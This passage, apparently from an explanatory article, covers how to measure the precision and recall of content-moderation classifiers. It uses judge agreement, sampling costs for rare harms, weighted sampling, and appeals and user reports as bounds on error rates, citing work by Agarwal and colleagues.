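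The company should keep every judge's answer as well as the majority verdict, so that it can score a classifier separately on agreed and disputed items. Imagine two classifiers tested on a set in which the judges agree on six items out of seven. The first is right on 98 percent of the agreed items and matches the majority on 60 percent of the disputed ones. The second scores 94 and 84 percent. Both have an overall accuracy of 92.6 percent, but the first makes a third as many mistakes on items that people find clear.

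The report on the test should give wrong removals and missed violations separately, with the sample size for each. It should also break them down by any factor likely to affect them, such as language or video length. A classifier that tends to pass long videos could have a recall of 80 percent overall, but 95 percent on short videos and 50 percent on long ones.

Measuring precision this way takes fairly little work, but measuring recall takes much more. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million posts. Judges check 500 of those flags and confirm 450, so about 9,000 of the flags are right. They then check 5,000 random posts from the 990,000 that the classifier passed and find five violations. Each sampled post represents 198 passed posts, so the classifier missed about 990 violations and its recall is about 90 percent.

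With three judges and two minutes per post, this takes 550 hours. Because the recall estimate depends on five posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent.

For rarer harms, reviewing a random sample takes too long to be practical. Meta estimated that nudity accounted for 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a random sample would need about 267,000 views to contain 200 examples. If three people each spent a minute on every view, the review would take more than 13,000 hours of work in total. Credible threats of violence may be much rarer than nudity and would then require an even larger sample.

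Companies can save work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, such as among posts that users have reported or that scored just below the cutoff. As long as they know each post's chance of selection, they can weight the results to represent all posts. But violations are still hard to rule out among posts that looked harmless to everyone. If judges check 2,500 of 900,000 such posts and find no violations, there could still be about 1,080 in the full 900,000.

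Developers can also write examples of a rare harm, or ask specialists to try to get past the classifier. This lets them test the classifier on hundreds of bomb-making requests without waiting for real ones. Such a test set measures how well the classifier finds the kinds of violation that the people who made it thought of, so it can't give a recall rate for real traffic. It also becomes less useful once developers have adjusted the classifier to pass it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend varied evaluators, adversarial tests and regularly refreshed test sets, but expect some shared blind spots to remain.

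Appeals can still be useful in a good test because they can show that a company has missed its target. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, or 4.7 percent. It has missed its target unless more than 36 percent of those reversals were themselves mistakes or favors. This holds even if the people who appealed weren't typical, because wrong removals that nobody appealed would only raise the true error rate.

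User reports can set an upper limit on recall in the same way. If reports lead the platform to confirm 140,000 violations that it had first left up, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88 percent, even if every removal was correct. This assumes that the 1,000,000 removals include every removal of violating content, and that the platform judged the reported posts by the same rules and evidence both times.

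These checks can't show that a classifier is good, since a platform can reduce both counts by rejecting more appeals and reports. Sometimes a classifier can't fail a check. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, for example, reversals can never exceed a limit of 3 percent, and Agarwal and colleagues would report that result as uninformative instead of as a pass. The check also needs a target that the company set in advance, and companies aren't required to set one under the Digital Services Act.

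Agarwal and colleagues prove that comparing reversals with the company's own audit instead tests the audit, not the classifier. If the audit puts wrong removals at no more than 30,000 and users win 35,000 appeals, something is clearly wrong. But if the classifier gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the audit's limit rises too, and the comparison will almost never flag a problem.
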